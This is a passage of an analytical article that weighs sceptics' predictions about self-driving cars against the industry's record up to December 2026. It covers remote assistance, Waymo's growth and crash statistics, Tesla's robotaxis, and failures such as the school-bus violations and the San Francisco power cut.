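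Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case works badly because there are so many of them. He said a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but can reason through a completely new situation. Olson thus agrees with a good part of Smith's argument, that stored patterns won't cover every situation on the road. He disagrees mainly about whether engineers can build a system that reasons.

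Patel similarly suggested to Karpathy that much of the long wait was spent developing robust perception and enough common sense to respond to, say, somebody waving traffic down the road, and that today's language and vision models provide these with almost no extra work. Karpathy wasn't sure how much the models provide that easily, and said they still have many gaps. If Patel is right, Smith's explanation and the engineers' overlap more than they seem to, since the cars were late partly because they lacked something like common sense, which engineers have been finding ways to supply.

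### The people behind the cars

Funk's objection was that remote workers control many self-driving vehicles. Cruise gave the most detailed figures in November 2023, when its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time. The company added that a session occurred every four to five miles and that one assistant served 15 to 20 cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. The cars therefore drove without help 96–98% of the time, which is close to Funk's 95%, but they look much worse when judged by the distance between requests. Cruise said that the cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, and that the assistants helped them find a way through but did not control them.

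Waymo has not published such a rate. In a letter of 17 February 2026, released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it said that requests per mile had fallen materially and that the software resolved the vast majority of them before an assistant answered. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

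By these figures, the assistants could do only a small share of the fleet's driving. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week. Waymo's cars cover some 4 million miles a week, which would take 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour. Even if every assistant steered a car for an entire shift, they would account for only about 6% of the driving time.

Waymo says in its letter that assistants check whether a car is empty or clean, answer its questions and suggest paths around obstacles. The software can reject or delay a suggestion, as it did in one example when a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path. A specially trained team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said that nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control, allowing them to take over a car and drive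 it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey asked seven companies how often people help their cars, and all seven refused to say.

The location of the staff has caused a separate dispute. Peña's written testimony for the Senate hearing of 4 February 2026 did not mention remote assistants. When Markey questioned him, he revealed that some of them were in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Waymo's letter later put the share at about half. The assistants there hold Philippine driving licences, and a signal between them and a car typically takes 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American centres. Markey's office considers the delay dangerous. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters to somebody deciding whether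 a bag is empty, though it would matter a lot to somebody steering a car. The assistants' knowledge of American road rules seems a better reason for concern.

Sceptics think that a car with such helpers isn't really autonomous. Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, called the operators "human crutches" and suspected that "all hell would break loose" without them. He quoted the safety expert Missy Cummings, who said they could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". Karpathy similarly said that companies have moved the person out of sight without removing them, though he admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Markey's office says that many of the cars pull over when they lose their connection, which it takes as a sign of dependence.

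The industry answers that advising is different from driving, and SAE's definitions make the same distinction. Andrew Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, complained that people reacted to Peña's admission as though Waymo had confessed to something shameful. He wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal.

The industry is right that the car, not the remote assistant, is driving. An assistant who takes several seconds to reply can't brake for a child, so the car has to avoid collisions by itself. But an assistant's advice can still be dangerous. Koopman points out that if an assistant wrongly answers a car's query about whether a traffic light is red, the software has no good way to catch the mistake. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out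 after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. In slides on remote assistance, Koopman (2026) argues that anyone who affects a car's behaviour shares responsibility for its safety.

Koopman regards today's robotaxis as hybrids in which a computer does most of the driving and human assistants supply the common sense. For that to be safe, the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened just before the request. The assistant also needs enough time and control to fix the problem, and the company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare.

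Smith may be right that some road events demand understanding, since people still handle them. But the company can run a service with cars that lack this understanding, as long as they need help rarely enough for a small staff to keep up. Several years of figures on help requests per mile would show whether the cars are becoming less dependent on people. Waymo has these figures but hasn't published them.

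### Level 4 as engineering, Level 5 as philosophy

Mind Matters has also published some of this case. In *Self-driving vehicles are just around the corner* (2018), Jonathan Bartlett, a programmer and a fellow of the center that runs Mind Matters, describes an "immense chasm" between Level 4 and Level 5. He argues that a Level 5 car has to handle every driving situation, recognise which one it is in, and manage the change from one to another. With *n* situations there are *n*² − *n* possible changes, so two situations give two changes and four give 12.

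Bartlett then says that each new situation makes the project an order of magnitude harder, but his formula contradicts this. Going from 10 situations to 11 raises the number of changes by 22%, from 90 to 110. The argument also fits hand-written rules better than a model that learns to drive from examples, where nobody writes separate code for each change. His experience with a shipping calculator is more persuasive. A clerk assured him that he had all the rules, but the day before launch he learned that other areas had different ones. He now expects at least twice as many troublesome situations as the experts can list.

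Bartlett (2020) called it a "category mistake" to expect machines to act like humans, and forecast that companies aiming directly for Level 5 would lose to those with an "ever-expanding Level 4". This is the reasoning behind the Mind Matters line that Level 4 is an engineering problem and Level 5 a philosophical one. The reasoning allows that a robotaxi business could succeed at Level 4 without humanlike understanding.

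But if the range of conditions is "ever-expanding", it is hard to say where the philosophical barrier lies. A company that keeps adding districts, speeds and kinds of weather will eventually reach Level 5 if nothing stops it. If the barrier is real, there should be places or conditions that companies keep trying to add but never can.

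## How the predictions had fared by December 2026

By December 2026 all eight of the promoters' deadlines had passed unmet. The sceptics did better, although some of their statements were so vague that they were unlikely to turn out false.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urmson, March 2015 | Hope that his son would need no licence by late 2019 | First driverless service for the general public opened in October 2020, in Phoenix suburbs | Missed |
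| Musk, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | No Level 5 car exists | Missed by nine years so far |
| Musk, January 2016 | Car crosses the country to its owner by about 2018 | No Tesla can do this | Missed |
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless ride-service car in large numbers by 2021 | Ford launched none, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | Missed |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 | Missed |
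| Zimmer, September 2016 | Car ownership all but over in major US cities by 2025 | Private cars still dominate in nearly all of them | Missed |
| General Motors, January 2018 | Mass production with no wheel or pedals by 2019 | GM never sold such a car and stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 | Missed |
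| MIT task force, 2020, cited by Smith and Funk | At least a decade to cover large areas | Services in parts of about 15 US cities | Open until 2030 |
| Bartlett, 2020 | Expanding Level 4 will beat aiming straight for Level 5 | Waymo leads, and Tesla's robotaxis also keep to set areas | Right so far |
| Smith and Funk, May 2021 | A go-anywhere, any-weather robotaxi "remains elusive" | Still true | Right |
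| Smith and Funk, May 2021 | Perfect constrained sites before crowded roads | Waymo started small, but on public roads | Half right |
| Smith, April 2024 | Level 5 is "not close" | Still absent 32 months later | Right so far |

The promoters gave dates, so their predictions were clearly wrong. Smith's "not close" had no date, so it would have been wrong only if Level 5 had arrived soon after he wrote it. He and Funk also made no forecast about Level 4, where nearly all the progress has been.

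### The companies that Smith and Funk wrote off

The 2021 essay, as reprinted in The Wire Science, lists six struggling companies but doesn't mention Waymo. Seven months before the essay appeared, Waymo had opened its driverless service to the general public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. That service was the best evidence available on whether driverless cars could work on public roads.

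Some of the listed companies did fade. The delivery-robot company Nuro absorbed Ike. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary, and Velodyne merged with a rival lidar maker. Uber never went back to building its own system, but it now offers Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

Two other companies recovered. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020, and in 2025 Zoox began offering public rides in Las Vegas in a vehicle with no steering wheel. Kodiak now supplies driverless trucks that haul sand on private roads in the Texas oilfields. It started on a constrained site, roughly as Smith and Funk recommended.

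Cruise, which the essay also leaves out, failed later and much more publicly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying in part that Cruise had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

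This is probably the best piece of evidence for Smith's view. Pulling over is one of the cautious defaults meant to make understanding unnecessary, but here it made the injuries worse. Almost any human driver would have known not to move the car. Even so, Cruise's remedy was ordinary engineering, a recall that changed what the software did after a collision.

### How large Waymo's service has become

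The most reliable ride counts come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, which Hubbard links to a pause of more than two months in its freeway driving.

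Waymo's target is one million paid rides a week across the country by the end of 2026. It reported half a million in the spring. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put more than 2,100 of Waymo's fleet of at least 3,800 cars in California. If the cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the national total in September would have been roughly 650,000 rides a week. On that estimate, Waymo would have to increase its weekly rides by more than half in three months to reach its target. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* had described a million a week as likely even earlier, by early 2026, based on the growth up to April 2025.

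Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The count is 15 if San José is separate from San Francisco. The areas in Herger's list add up to roughly 1,600 square miles, and in October Waymo announced nearly 250 more, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Together they cover a little less than the land area of Delaware. Waymo's Phoenix service area alone has grown from about 50 square miles to 350 in six years.

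Whether this counts as "large areas" in the MIT task force's sense is a matter of judgment. Millions of people live inside these zones, but the zones cover only about 0.05% of the country's land and still mostly exclude rural roads and heavy snow. The freeway pause shows that an operating domain can shrink, but Waymo restored freeway service, so the pause isn't an example of the permanent barrier that Smith's argument depends on.

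In the same California data, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that cars were preparing new territory, or that the freeway pause left them badly placed, but the data don't show which explanation is right. Empty miles matter a lot to whether the business makes money, though they are little evidence of how well the cars drive. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo has borrowed $5 billion and wants to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Seventeen years after Google started the project, Waymo still needs outside money to grow, which fits Smith and Funk's description of a moonshot.

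The filing also gives a partial measure of how much the cars depend on people. Waymo reported 161,824 stops in the quarter at which remote staff helped a car, about one for every 25 rides or every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same in both quarters. If the cars were steadily becoming more reliable, that rate should fall, though two quarters is a short time, and Waymo was returning to freeways and preparing new areas during the second.

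### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started gradually removing these safety monitors on 22 January 2026. As late as August, Bonk (2026) reported only that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating without supervision, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, by November Tesla served eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules mean that a driver still supervises each car.

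Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab is close to what Ford promised for 2021 and General Motors for 2019.

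Tesla was well behind Waymo in driverless miles. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Tesla drove 558,000 miles without a monitor in its best week, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million a week in the spring. Tesla did pass Waymo's spring average for Austin during one week in October, and Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Tesla also had more driverless cars registered in Texas in mid-November, with 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). But miles are a better measure than registrations, because a registered car may not be carrying anyone.

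In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving. It probably did, because Tesla had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors by the end of September, and nine more weeks at its best October rate would have brought that total to about 7 million.

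In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, had more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025. These are the companies' own figures, and China has no public equivalent of California's quarterly filings. Even so, the figures make it harder to treat Waymo as a special case, since several companies using different hardware on different streets have reached Level 4.

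### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The main peer-reviewed evidence is a study by Waymo's own researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took human crash rates from police records for the same areas, adjusted them for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and compared them with Waymo's rates for each type of crash. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who caused it.

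eWeek reported that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 96% fewer at intersections. Serious crashes were so rare that the 95% confidence interval for the 85% figure ran from 39% to 99%.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271 million miles, up to June 2026, with Atlanta added. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, which is 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. This implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, so a few lucky months can no longer explain the result. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, or 841 fewer crashes.

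How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. An older version of Waymo's safety page compares them with people driving on surface streets, which is right for cars that keep off freeways. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so the benchmark has to change as Waymo adds them, or its cars will look safer than they are. Unreported crashes make Waymo look worse than it is if the comparison doesn't correct for them. Police never hear about roughly 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and 60% of those with only property damage, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), while robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes.

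Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. This is a good objection to claims about Level 5 but a weak one to claims about Waymo's service, because the human benchmark comes from the same cities. A better objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend may care more about that comparison.

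Another objection is that crash statistics leave out delays to emergency vehicles, which could lead to deaths. An article on thevergetoday.pages.dev describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The delay doesn't appear in the statistics because there was no collision.

Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. RAND's threshold was 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo has only just driven that far. Its cars had also been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, both after other vehicles ran into them. The injury results, however, would be very hard to explain away. In the places and conditions where it operates, Waymo is almost certainly safer than the average human driver, whether or not its cars understand anything.

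Tesla's record is too small to support any such conclusion. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 crashes in NHTSA's data over nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September. That is about 12 per million miles, with a plausible range of 8 to 18. Waymo's reports to California show six collisions per million miles in the third quarter, but the cities and reporting rules differ.

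The newsletter's evidence does not fully support its title. Many of the contacts are ones a human driver would never report. The Cybercab's eight crashes, half of which involved supervised cars, included a pothole struck at 5 miles per hour and an SUV touched at 0.4 (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Tesla's own summary is no better supported. In July the company announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), although its driverless cars had been having about three crashes a month since May. At the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities, 2 million miles would produce fewer than one serious-injury crash, so having none over that distance would prove very little.

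Outsiders have also had trouble checking what happened in Tesla's crashes. For months Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes similar redactions in the federal records on its driver-assistance systems. The robotaxi descriptions that are now public show that in five crashes, three of them since January, a remote employee was driving the car, usually because it had stopped and couldn't continue. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

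### Four failures and their causes

American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign. In late 2025 the Austin school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars driving past these signs, sometimes after first stopping. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software. The district kept recording violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry.

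The failure of several software updates to fix the problem helps Smith's case, because a person who knows that children may be about to cross would stay stopped without repeated correction. Still, the violations look like an engineering failure, since the rule is simple and buses are common. At least one was also partly an operational failure, because it followed a remote assistant's mistaken answer about the bus.

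On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school during morning drop-off. The child's injuries were minor. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car moving at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6.

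The car's reaction was therefore very good, but NHTSA is investigating whether it should have been going more slowly to begin with. Waymo compared it with a human driver approaching at the same speed. A driver who saw the school, the children and the double-parked cars might have been going 10 mph. If so, the car failed to read the scene, which makes this the closest of the four cases to what Smith means by a lack of understanding. Engineers could still deal with much of the problem by setting a lower speed near schools at drop-off time.

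On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Their software treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late. Waymo paused the service, then changed the software so that cars would take account of a wider power cut and cross dark junctions more readily.

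The cars' software could determine the right response, so the failure was mainly operational. A staff of assistants large enough for a normal day can be far too small when the whole fleet has the same problem at once.

At the end of March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on fast roads, leaving passengers stuck inside. Local police blamed a system malfunction. Baidu got the passengers out and the cars moving again, but without a detailed public account of the cause, outsiders can't judge whether the repair will last. Unusual events on the road didn't cause the failure, so it isn't evidence about the cars' understanding. It was a failure of engineering and operations that disabled many cars at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. It also violates RAND's assumption that every mile is independent.
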